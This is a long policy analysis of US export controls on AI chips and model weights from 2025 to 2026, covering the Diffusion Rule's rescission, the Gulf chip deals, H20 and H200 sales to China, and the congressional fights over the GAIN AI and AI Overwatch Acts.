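An order for 1,000 H100s would come to 15.8 million points, so the company could buy them without a licence. It would have to buy straight from the exporter rather than through a distributor, and certify that it had not exceeded the yearly limit. The exporter would have to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping.

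The exporter would need a licence for 10,000 H100s. It would have to show BIS a firm purchase order, so that nobody could reserve quota for chips they might never buy. BIS would presume approval as long as Poland had room under its cap, which the law firm Perkins Coie also puts at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. This order would use up a fifth of Poland's three-year allowance. Once the cap was full, BIS would refuse further applications from any company. The Polish government could double the cap by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips.

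The Warsaw company would have to become a "validated end user" to own 80,000 H100s. Several American departments would examine its ownership, business ties to China and security. It would have to screen everyone with access to the site, turn away anyone who had worked for the Chinese government's armed forces or intelligence services, plan the security of each shipment, and report lost chips within 30 days. In return it would get its own allowance, which did not count against Poland's. By 2027 a single validated company could own more than six times as much computing power as the ordinary cap allowed the whole country.

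BIS deliberately kept the national caps low to push large buyers into accepting its security conditions. It also set the allowances for validated companies about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so even a validated Polish company could not have matched the leading American developers.

American and allied cloud companies could get a broader approval that covered data centres in many countries. They could put up to 7 per cent of their total computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25 per cent in total outside the allied countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Microsoft could therefore have built a much larger data centre in Warsaw than a new Polish competitor could. The rule did not restrict the use of American models over the internet, so customers in Poland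 could have kept using them.

### The first control on model weights

BIS created an entry on its control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It used training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures if someone developed them. Sending such weights abroad required a licence. BIS would by default deny licences for countries outside the allied group, reasoning that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's abilities.

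An exemption let American and allied companies store their own models' weights in most countries if they met security conditions, such as keeping the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave through any connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. BIS delayed the deadline for the main security conditions until January 2026, eight months after the deadline for the rest of the rule, so companies never had to meet them.

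The control also covered models trained abroad, by applying the foreign direct product rule to models as it had already been applied to chips. A company in Singapore that used American chips to train a model above the threshold would have needed Washington's permission to send the weights to most other countries.

The controls on model weights had wide exemptions. Export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but BIS exempted foreign employees of American and allied companies from this restriction. A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore let a Chinese engineer work on its weights without a licence. BIS also exempted any model whose developer published the weights, because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Closed models no more capable than the best open one were exempt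 too, since there would be little reason to steal them.

Under this last exemption, any sufficiently strong open model from China would have raised the level at which the control applied to American companies. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

4E091 gave limited protection against the theft that some safety advocates feared. A licence requirement stops a company from sending its weights to a customer abroad, but it does not prevent a hacker from copying them from a server in California. The conditions that would have made theft harder applied mainly to weights stored in other countries. BIS also put no limits on what American developers could train or use at home, which was consistent with the competition case on the question where it differs most from the safety case.

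### Sellers, allies and seven senators

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, and Oracle, which was building data centres abroad, called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. The European Commission complained that it split the EU's single market. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell had warned against "draconian" restrictions the same month. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration in February 2025 to drop the caps on middle-group countries but keep the security standards for data centres. Microsoft could meet those standards more easily than most of its competitors.

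In April seven Republican senators wrote to Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, asking him to withdraw the rule before companies had to start complying on 15 May. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska led the letter. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, signed it along with Thom Tillis, Markwayne Mullin, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville. Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the full text.

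The senators agreed with denying chips to China, which they described as "already rightly restricted", but objected to how the rule treated other countries. They could not see why Israel, a close ally, was in the middle group. They thought American companies would struggle to comply with the rule, and the government would struggle even more to enforce it. They also expected buyers who could not get enough American chips to turn to cheap Chinese ones, or to develop their own technology that American controls would not cover. They argued that China would then control a market that American companies dominated at the time.

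Their description was unfair in places. They wrote that only the eighteen allies would have access to American technology, but then described the limited access that everyone else would have. The prediction about Chinese chips was also weak in the short run. Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand even in China, so a Polish company that was refused a 51,000th H100 would have had trouble finding a Chinese replacement. The argument is stronger over ten years, because customers who build their software around one company's chips find it expensive to switch, and a country that expects rationing has a reason to look for another supplier early.

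The letter matters because it came from people who shared the aim of the October 2022 controls. For them, beating China meant keeping chips from China and selling as many as possible to countries that might otherwise buy Chinese ones. The Biden officials who wrote the rule also wanted to beat China, but they focused mostly on who would control the clusters that trained the most powerful models. People who expected AGI soon saw a risk in having a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi at all, while the rest were concerned that Huawei might build it if American companies couldn't.

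### The case for keeping it

Some of the more careful defences of the rule came from people who had long argued for governing AI through chips. Lennart Heim, co-lead author on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the rule for the RAND Corporation in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). He treated it as an attempt to build an American-led AI ecosystem abroad while the United States still had bargaining power. Countries wanted chips they could get nowhere else, so Washington could ask for secure data centres in exchange. On this view, the shortage of Chinese chips that weakens the argument of the Ricketts letter is also the reason to act quickly, since American bargaining power will shrink as China makes more.

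Anthropic supported the rule in a submission to the US government, *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), but asked for changes. It wanted middle-group countries with well-protected data centres to get more chips through agreements with the United States, which was close to the partnership Ricketts had in mind. It disagreed with him about small orders. Anthropic thought that letting each buyer order about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence made smuggling easy, and it wanted a lower limit and more money for enforcement. It mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales".

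Most of Anthropic's argument was about staying ahead of China rather than preventing catastrophe. This may reflect what Anthropic believes, or what it expected a Republican administration to listen to. The company also stood to gain from restrictions on foreign competitors, as Yandle's bootleggers did from the Sunday laws. But commercial interest does not fully explain its position, because it was arguing against the trade group that represents Amazon, its largest cloud supplier and a major investor.

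After the administration abandoned the rule, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for parts of it to be restored. In a July 2025 letter, included in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025), they agreed with critics that the rule was too complicated, but wanted a replacement that kept most AI infrastructure in the United States and imposed strong security requirements on data centres abroad. The old rule had come closest to the first demand by requiring American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the country.

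The senators worried mainly about offshoring. Foreign governments were offering generous subsidies, and the senators feared that cloud companies would build abroad to get them, moving construction jobs overseas and leaving advanced military AI in countries that did not share American interests. They did not mention pandemics, loss of control or any of the other dangers that concern AI safety advocates. Yet the security requirements they asked for were close to what Anthropic wanted and Microsoft had offered to accept. Almost everyone who wanted to keep part of the rule wanted to keep the security requirements, but the caps had little support outside the group that had designed them.

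### Rescission without a replacement

By 7 May 2025, the administration's plan to rescind the rule was publicly known. Senator Ricketts welcomed the decision in *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration’s Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) and offered to help write a new rule that "promotes partnership with our friends and allies". On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the existing rule. BIS also promised to rescind it formally and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

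Nobody outside the government knew what the replacement would look like. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possibilities, including worldwide licensing without tiers, deals with individual governments, and controls aimed at smuggling centres in South-East Asia. The administration eventually tried the last two.

The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for eighteen months after the government told its officials to ignore it. In November 2025 Warren asked GAO whether BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department would have had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO found the decision not to enforce was a rule, but that the promised rescission was still only a plan. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26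 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

### The Gulf deals

The administration approved large exports before it had a new rule in place. On 13 May 2025, the day the administration dropped the old rule, Nvidia announced during President Trump's visit to Riyadh that it would sell 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Two days later, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Five gigawatts is about 200 times the power that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

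The default cap under the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE about 50,000 H100s over three years. Comparing the whole campus with that cap is a little misleading, because chips owned by approved American cloud companies did not count against it, and those companies might have built a good part of the campus legally. G42's share is a clearer comparison. Each Blackwell chip has at least twice the score of an H100, so G42's 100,000 chips would have been more than double what a validated company could own at the end of 2025.

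David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, defended the deals as a way to tie rich and ambitious countries to American technology before Huawei could supply them. He thought fears of smuggling were exaggerated, because modern AI servers come in racks that weigh about two tonnes, and an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said Beijing was looking for indirect access to American chips and called for verifiable safeguards before any more agreements went ahead. His committee had already raised concerns about G42, which had worked with Chinese companies before promising to cut its ties with them.

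Sacks and Moolenaar were both Republicans who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about whether half a million chips a year in the Gulf would help. Counting servers would settle only part of their argument, because an inspector can confirm that a server is still in Abu Dhabi but not who is using it over the internet. Warren and Rounds objected to building the data centres abroad at all, so even a perfect count would not have satisfied them. Safety advocates also worried about where developers would store the weights of their best models, and how far they could rely on the security of a site on another government's territory.

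Commerce approved the sales more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of the newest Blackwell chips, with security and reporting conditions. It could set these conditions because exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia had required licences since October 2023, independently of the Diffusion Rule.

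### The rules in late 2026

BIS published an interim rule on 19 November 2026. It closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries, and finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the worldwide caps and the control on model weights, 4E091, are gone. BIS kept the exemption for companies that develop, make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

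BIS replaced the three tiers with the older list of countries to which exports need a licence. That list includes China and the Gulf states, and BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had determined these five carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips ending up elsewhere. In the five countries, buyers with an American parent company are exempt from the new requirement, but the exporter has to report the sale.

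The Warsaw company can therefore buy H100s without a licence or a cap, as it could before 2025, unless the seller knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese customers. A similar company in Kuala Lumpur is worse off than it was before Biden's rule. It now needs a licence for any number of advanced chips, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without one. An Abu Dhabi company's access to chips still depends on what the two governments agree. Israel, whose treatment annoyed the seven senators, is again one of the countries that need no licence.

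The security conditions that Anthropic, Microsoft, Warren and Rounds all supported have not returned as a general system. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, but most partner countries no longer need one. The US also has no standing export control on model weights, although in June 2026 the government issued a licence order covering Anthropic's models.

The new rule may still change, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Existing data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain licences. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually attribute their own rules to others, so the wording suggests that the Commerce Department wanted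 some distance from this one, though the announcement does not explain why. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

### Motive, party and commerce

Party loyalty clearly played some part in the fight over the Diffusion Rule. All seven signatories of the Ricketts letter were Republicans, who praised President Trump in the first sentence and called the rule a "midnight" measure of the outgoing president. If a Republican administration had written the rule, some of them might have complained more quietly about Israel. But party does not explain why Cantwell, a Democrat, had joined Cruz in warning against tight restrictions, why Rounds wanted parts of the rule back, or why Moolenaar questioned his own president's deals in the Gulf. Ricketts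 himself was consistent about China whichever party held the White House, and in December 2025 he co-wrote a bill to stop the Trump administration from selling China better chips.

It is hard to tell whether the senators were motivated by commercial interests or conviction, because they and the chip companies both argued that rationing would drive customers to China. The companies had a financial reason to say so. The senators may have believed it, or may just have heard it most often from lobbyists. Commercial interest does explain which parts of the rule had defenders. Large cloud companies could accept security standards that smaller rivals would find expensive, but caps limited their own growth.

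People's motives explain their broad positions fairly well. Those who put competition first wanted partners to get chips easily, while those who put safety first wanted partners to have chips if they could protect them. Motives explain the disagreements among hawks much less well. Ricketts, Moolenaar, Sacks and the Biden officials all cared most about China, but they disagreed about whether a partner's data centre was a customer won from Huawei or a place where China might gain access to American chips. Their views depended on how soon they expected AGI, how many chips they thought China could make, and how much they trusted the partner.

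The November 2026 rule offers a way to test the senators' reasoning. Malaysia and Brazil are partners too, and their companies could turn to Chinese chips if Washington makes American ones hard to get. If the senators who objected to Biden's limits on partner countries accept President Trump's, party will seem a more important reason for their objections than it does now. Their silence alone would not prove much, though, because they could fairly reply that five countries with a known smuggling risk are different from well over a hundred without one.

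## The fight over chip sales to China, 2025–2026

The Diffusion Rule had divided China hawks over chip exports to Poland and the Gulf, but most of them joined safety advocates in opposing sales to China. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, let them resume, and then agreed to license a chip with nearly seven times the processing score. Congress tried and failed to intervene in 2025, but by early December 2026 it was close to passing a stronger bill. A month earlier, allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had damaged the company's standing in Washington.

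### The H20 and the trade talks

Nvidia built the H20 to score just under the 2023 limits, so at first it could sell the chip to China without a licence. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed one, and the company warned investors that the change could cost it $5.5 billion. Three months later the administration quietly changed its mind and assured Nvidia that it could ship the chip again, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

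American and Chinese officials were negotiating over trade at the time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked H20 sales to the deal for Chinese rare earth magnets, which had also led BIS to drop its restrictions on chip-design software. He argued too that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chip sales to China. This was an odd condition for a security licence, because it did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed in Chinese hands, and there was little reason to require a licence for harmless chips.

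Whether the H20 counts as a weak chip depends on what it is used for. The table compares it with the two stronger chips that later became part of the dispute.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Stopped in April 2025, resumed from July |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
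| Best Blackwell chip | About 56,000 | 8,000 | No sales |

The processing score matters most for training a model, while memory speed matters more for inference, when a finished model answers questions. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip must read much of the model from memory, and it often spends longer waiting for that data than calculating. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which Washington had kept from China since 2022.

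### Twenty signatures

On 28 July 2025 twenty people wrote to Lutnick asking him to stop the H20 sales again. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the letter. The group campaigns for safeguards on AI, and its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman and Pentagon official. Most of the other signatories had backgrounds in national security. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; David Feith, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council; and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral. Oren Cass, who ran American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants the government to do more for American industry, also signed.

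The signatories argued that the H20 was better than the H100 at inference, which had driven much of the recent progress in AI. They relied on a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Tim Fist, one of the paper's three authors, also signed the letter. The claim is right about producing text, but not about all of inference. A model must first process the question and any documents that come with it, and that work depends on arithmetic, at which the H100 is more than six times as fast. Still, the letter gave a good reason not to judge a chip by its processing score alone.

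The signatories also thought that selling chips to China would leave fewer for Americans. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which use many of the same components and packaging plants as Blackwell chips. The signatories' evidence of a shortage was uneven. They cited research which found that meeting forecasts for American data centres would require 90 per cent of the world's chip supply through 2030, which could mean either that chips are very scarce or that the forecasts are too high.

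They repeated the familiar argument about military-civil fusion, saying they expected the Chinese army to use the H20 and the models that ran on it, even though the main buyers were nominally civilian companies. They added that retreating on the H20 would make American resolve look weak and might encourage the 24 other countries that needed a licence to ask for similar access.

All of this belongs to the competition case. The letter did not mention engineered pathogens, loss of control over AI, or any other catastrophe. It also did not suggest that Chinese developers might take fewer precautions than American ones. Carson's group raised these concerns elsewhere, but this letter had to persuade Lutnick and be acceptable to nineteen other people, many of whom had spent their careers working on China.

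### American buyers first

The hawks' main attempt to limit the sales by law was the GAIN AI Act, which Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Under the act, a chipmaker that wanted a licence to sell advanced chips to China would first have to offer them to American customers and show that it had no backlog of American orders.

On 9 September 2025 Carson and Cass wrote to Senate leaders in support. In their letter, also published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), they stressed that the bill put no restrictions on partners and allies. It covered only "countries of concern", meaning those under a comprehensive American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and countries that host an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities. Hawks who had opposed limits on Israel and Poland earlier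 in the year therefore had no reason to oppose this bill.

Nvidia replied that there was no shortage. Carson and Cass quoted what Huang had told investors a few weeks earlier: "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." Nvidia said he had been talking about cloud companies, which had rented out all the chips they owned, and that it could still fill new orders. Carson and Cass also argued that if Nvidia was right, the bill would cost it almost nothing, because it could supply every American buyer and then sell to China. This was their best argument, though it ignored the delay and legal risk of having to prove that no backlog existed.

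Yet it also exposed a weakness in the bill, because a rule based on scarcity allows sales once the scarcity ends. Nvidia might then have enough spare chips to sell China far more, and they would be just as useful to the Chinese army. Anyone who feared what China would do with the chips had to hope that American demand would exceed supply for years. Carson and Cass did cite forecasts that the packaging bottleneck would last until 2028.

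Restricting sales to China also posed a difficulty for safety advocates, because chips that don't go to China go to American laboratories, which would use them to build more powerful models sooner. Carson presented this as a benefit. In MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, a press release from Carson's group, he said that if Americans wanted their laboratories to develop the best AI, the solution was to sell them the chips first. A China hawk could readily make that argument, but it is harder to reconcile with wanting AI to arrive more slowly, unless American developers use their lead to proceed more cautiously.

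The press release introduced another joint letter, sent the week President Trump met President Xi Jinping and discussed chip sales with him. Pottinger, Feith and Cass signed again, joined by Chris McGuire, one of the small White House group behind the 2022 controls. The coalition now included officials from both the Biden and first Trump administrations.

### Nvidia and the "doomers"

In September 2025, Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule a self-defeating policy based on "doomer science fiction," using an insult for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. It presented the GAIN AI Act as an attempt to revive the rule, and accused the bill's supporters of telling Congress false stories about chip supply in order to overturn the president's AI plan. On a podcast that month, Huang also criticized the other half of the alliance, saying that people who called themselves China hawks were wearing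 a badge of shame.

Nvidia was evidently trying to persuade Republicans that the bill was not their own. The comparison with the Diffusion Rule would have been fair if the GAIN AI Act had rationed chips for the whole world, and an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware had described the bill as putting American buyers ahead of allies as well as rivals. Carson, Cass and Banks disputed that description.

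Banks, a close supporter of the president, used the president's language to defend a bill that the president's advisers disliked, and did not argue about whether AI was dangerous. *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) quoted him as saying that the bill "helps America beat China", would not restrict exports to allies and "puts America First". Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate and a longtime hawk, endorsed it the same week, and it was difficult to portray either man as a front for people who feared AI.

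The accusation was partly true. A group worried about AI risk was organising letters for the bill, and Anthropic supported it. But Carson had left catastrophe out of the letters, which gave Nvidia very little to quote against him. A senator who thought fears of runaway AI were nonsense could still accept every claim in the letters. The bill would have had the same effect on exports whatever its supporters feared.

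Microsoft came out for the GAIN AI Act in November, and Amazon reportedly told Senate staff in private that it also supported the bill. Both had belonged to the trade group that opposed tighter controls a year earlier, and Microsoft had asked the administration to drop the Diffusion Rule's caps. Their interests are enough to explain the change, because the Act, unlike the caps, put American cloud companies ahead of their Chinese competitors in the queue for chips. In this they resembled the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, who support a regulation because they profit from it. Support from two of Nvidia's biggest customers also made it harder to dismiss the bill as bad for American technology.

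The White House wanted the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. On 3 December 2025 Huang met the president and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. The act had been in the Senate's version of the bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text they published a few days later. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

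### The H200 goes on sale

On 8 December 2025, the day after the text came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. He said Blackwell chips were not part of the arrangement.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. The rule required testing at an independent American laboratory. Exporters also had to screen their customers and, for each product, keep the computing power they shipped to China below half of what they sold in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, so testing brought them into the United States, where the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The limit on processing performance, 21,000, was just high enough to include AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

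Exporters also had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. The GAIN AI Act, which failed to pass, had contained a very similar requirement. Its supporters therefore got part of what they wanted, although officials who favored the sales would decide whether a certification was good enough.

The scale of the licensing became public in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures reported in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for. Tencent got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon had identified all four as having links to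 the Chinese military.

An H200 has the same processing score as an H100. Tencent's approvals alone therefore came to about three times what the Diffusion Rule would have let all companies in Poland combined import under ordinary licences over three years. China received fewer chips than the approvals allowed, because companies did not complete all the sales. Nvidia called its shipments limited and said in November that it had stopped them. BIS replied that its rule set strict conditions and that it had kept Congress informed throughout.

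The figures complicate the administration's case for selling second-rate chips to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That case is stronger if the companies use the chips to run shopping sites than if the army can use whatever Tencent buys, as the July letter assumed. But none of the figures shows that any H200 reached a military user.

### What Amodei said at Davos

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attacked the H200 decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos a week after the rule appeared, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He said the chips would help build something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, and that it mattered enormously which government controlled it. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in weaker Chinese rivals, but the remark also risked straining its relationship with Nvidia, which had agreed two months earlier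 to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

So far this was the hawks' argument with higher stakes. On stage with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Amodei gave a reason that appears in neither of the 2025 letters that Carson's group published in full. Both men said they would prefer AI to develop more slowly, but Amodei thought they could not slow down while Chinese developers were racing to overtake them. If China did not get the chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

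He set out the same idea a few days later in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that denying chips to autocracies would hold them back by a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead.

The letters and Amodei agree on the policy and on much of the reasoning, but disagree about what the United States should do once it has the lead. Carson and Cass, writing to the Senate, wanted American companies to have more chips so that they could innovate faster, while Amodei wanted to be able to go slower. The GAIN AI Act regulated only the order in which buyers got chips, so it did not force anyone to choose between these goals.

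Amodei's version also has a problem that the hawks' version does not. A deal between him and Hassabis would leave out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which could carry on at full speed, and competition law might forbid it anyway. A government could impose the same pause on everyone, but few of the senators who supported chip controls in 2025 were proposing that.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Several members of Congress tried again at once. Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons had introduced a bill days before the H200 announcement to stop the government from approving sales of better chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, got furthest. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, and Banks championed it in the Senate.

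According to Faisal, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the version headed for the defence bill would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as good as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips before the sale went ahead. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, added language about Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

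The bar would change little at first, since the government already does not let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. It would mainly take the decision away from the president. Trump had talked in 2025 about allowing a cut-down Blackwell chip, and officials had twice in eight months approved chips for China that someone in the government had considered too dangerous to sell. Under the bar, he could not offer Blackwell chips in exchange for soybean purchases or magnet supplies for a year and a half. That would change how Washington uses export controls and limit any future president who wanted to trade chips for a safety agreement.

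If the bill became law in December 2026, the bar could expire eighteen months later, in the middle of 2028. If Nvidia's best chips kept improving at their recent rate, their performance would roughly double by then. Blackwell would be about as far behind the best American chips as the H200 was when Trump approved it, and a future administration could use the same argument to sell it. In practice, the bar would keep China a generation or two behind rather than deny it Blackwell permanently, which is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

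The 30-day review is the part of the bill that could affect H200 sales, but it may be a weak check. Mast modelled his bill on the law for foreign arms sales, under which Congress has to pass a joint resolution to stop a sale and the president can veto it. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. If the final text follows the same model, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop H200 sales over a president's veto.

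The review would still have some effect. Officials would have to tell Congress before a sale, rather than months later, what they planned to sell and to whom, and the administration would have faced trouble over the numbers for Tencent and Alibaba much sooner. A company might also hesitate to apply for a licence if that put its customers' names before a hostile committee.

### Into the defence bill

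The bill's supporters attached it to the NDAA for the same reason Banks had used the NDAA in 2025. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one section has to sign or veto the whole bill. In mid-July 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the AI Overwatch Act was set to go into the Senate's version, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. All three had sponsors from both parties. The Chinese embassy said that Beijing firmly rejected the insertion of "negative content about China".

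According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the two companies spent the late summer asking the administration to remove or soften the measures. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations with Xi. In September, as the two presidents met, she and other Senate Democrats raised export controls again at a press conference (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators still had to agree on a final text, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had been dropped the year before.

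In early November, reports appeared that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities reportedly suspected her of spying for China, and suspected Megaspeed of helping Chinese companies get restricted chips. Beijing denied that she was a spy. Huang stepped down as chief executive but soon returned. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

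Congress reacted quickly. On 10 November Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who thought the news had made the chip bills more likely to pass. Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said he favoured limits on chip exports and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). A Senate aide told Reuters that congressional Republicans were keen to add new restrictions to the defence bill.

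Some conservatives still objected. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wanted the chip measures kept out of the NDAA, and argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Scissors and Wong (2026) took the opposite view in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They wrote that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

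Export controls fall under the Senate Banking Committee, so the negotiators needed the approval of its chairman, Tim Scott, which was the last one outstanding. On 3 December he signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shortly afterwards he opened a televised hearing with Huang, exactly a year after Huang visited the committee's Republicans.

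### Scott, Warren and Huang

The opening statements that day illustrated how the alliance works. Scott said there would be a winner in the contest to control machine intelligence and that "losing this race is not an option". Warren first called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). She then said that, whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

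This is a clear example of the kind of agreement Sunstein described. Scott wanted American companies to lead and Warren wanted to restrain them, but they supported the same three bills. Warren stated the disagreement and set it aside. She is not a pure example of a safety advocate, because her complaints about Nvidia's profits and its influence over the government would apply even if AI posed no catastrophic risk. But she openly wanted limits at home, and Scott did not treat that as a reason to distrust her on China.

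Huang said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. The day before, CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) had reported that he would also promise to find out what had happened. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He repeated his position that American companies should compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government allowed it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, called this "totally unacceptable". Ricketts told Huang that he did not believe anything Huang said.

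Huang's view of older chips was still close to the administration's. Two weeks earlier the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. His position is compatible with a ban on Blackwell sales, but it suggests the administration would resist if Congress used the 30-day review against H200 sales.

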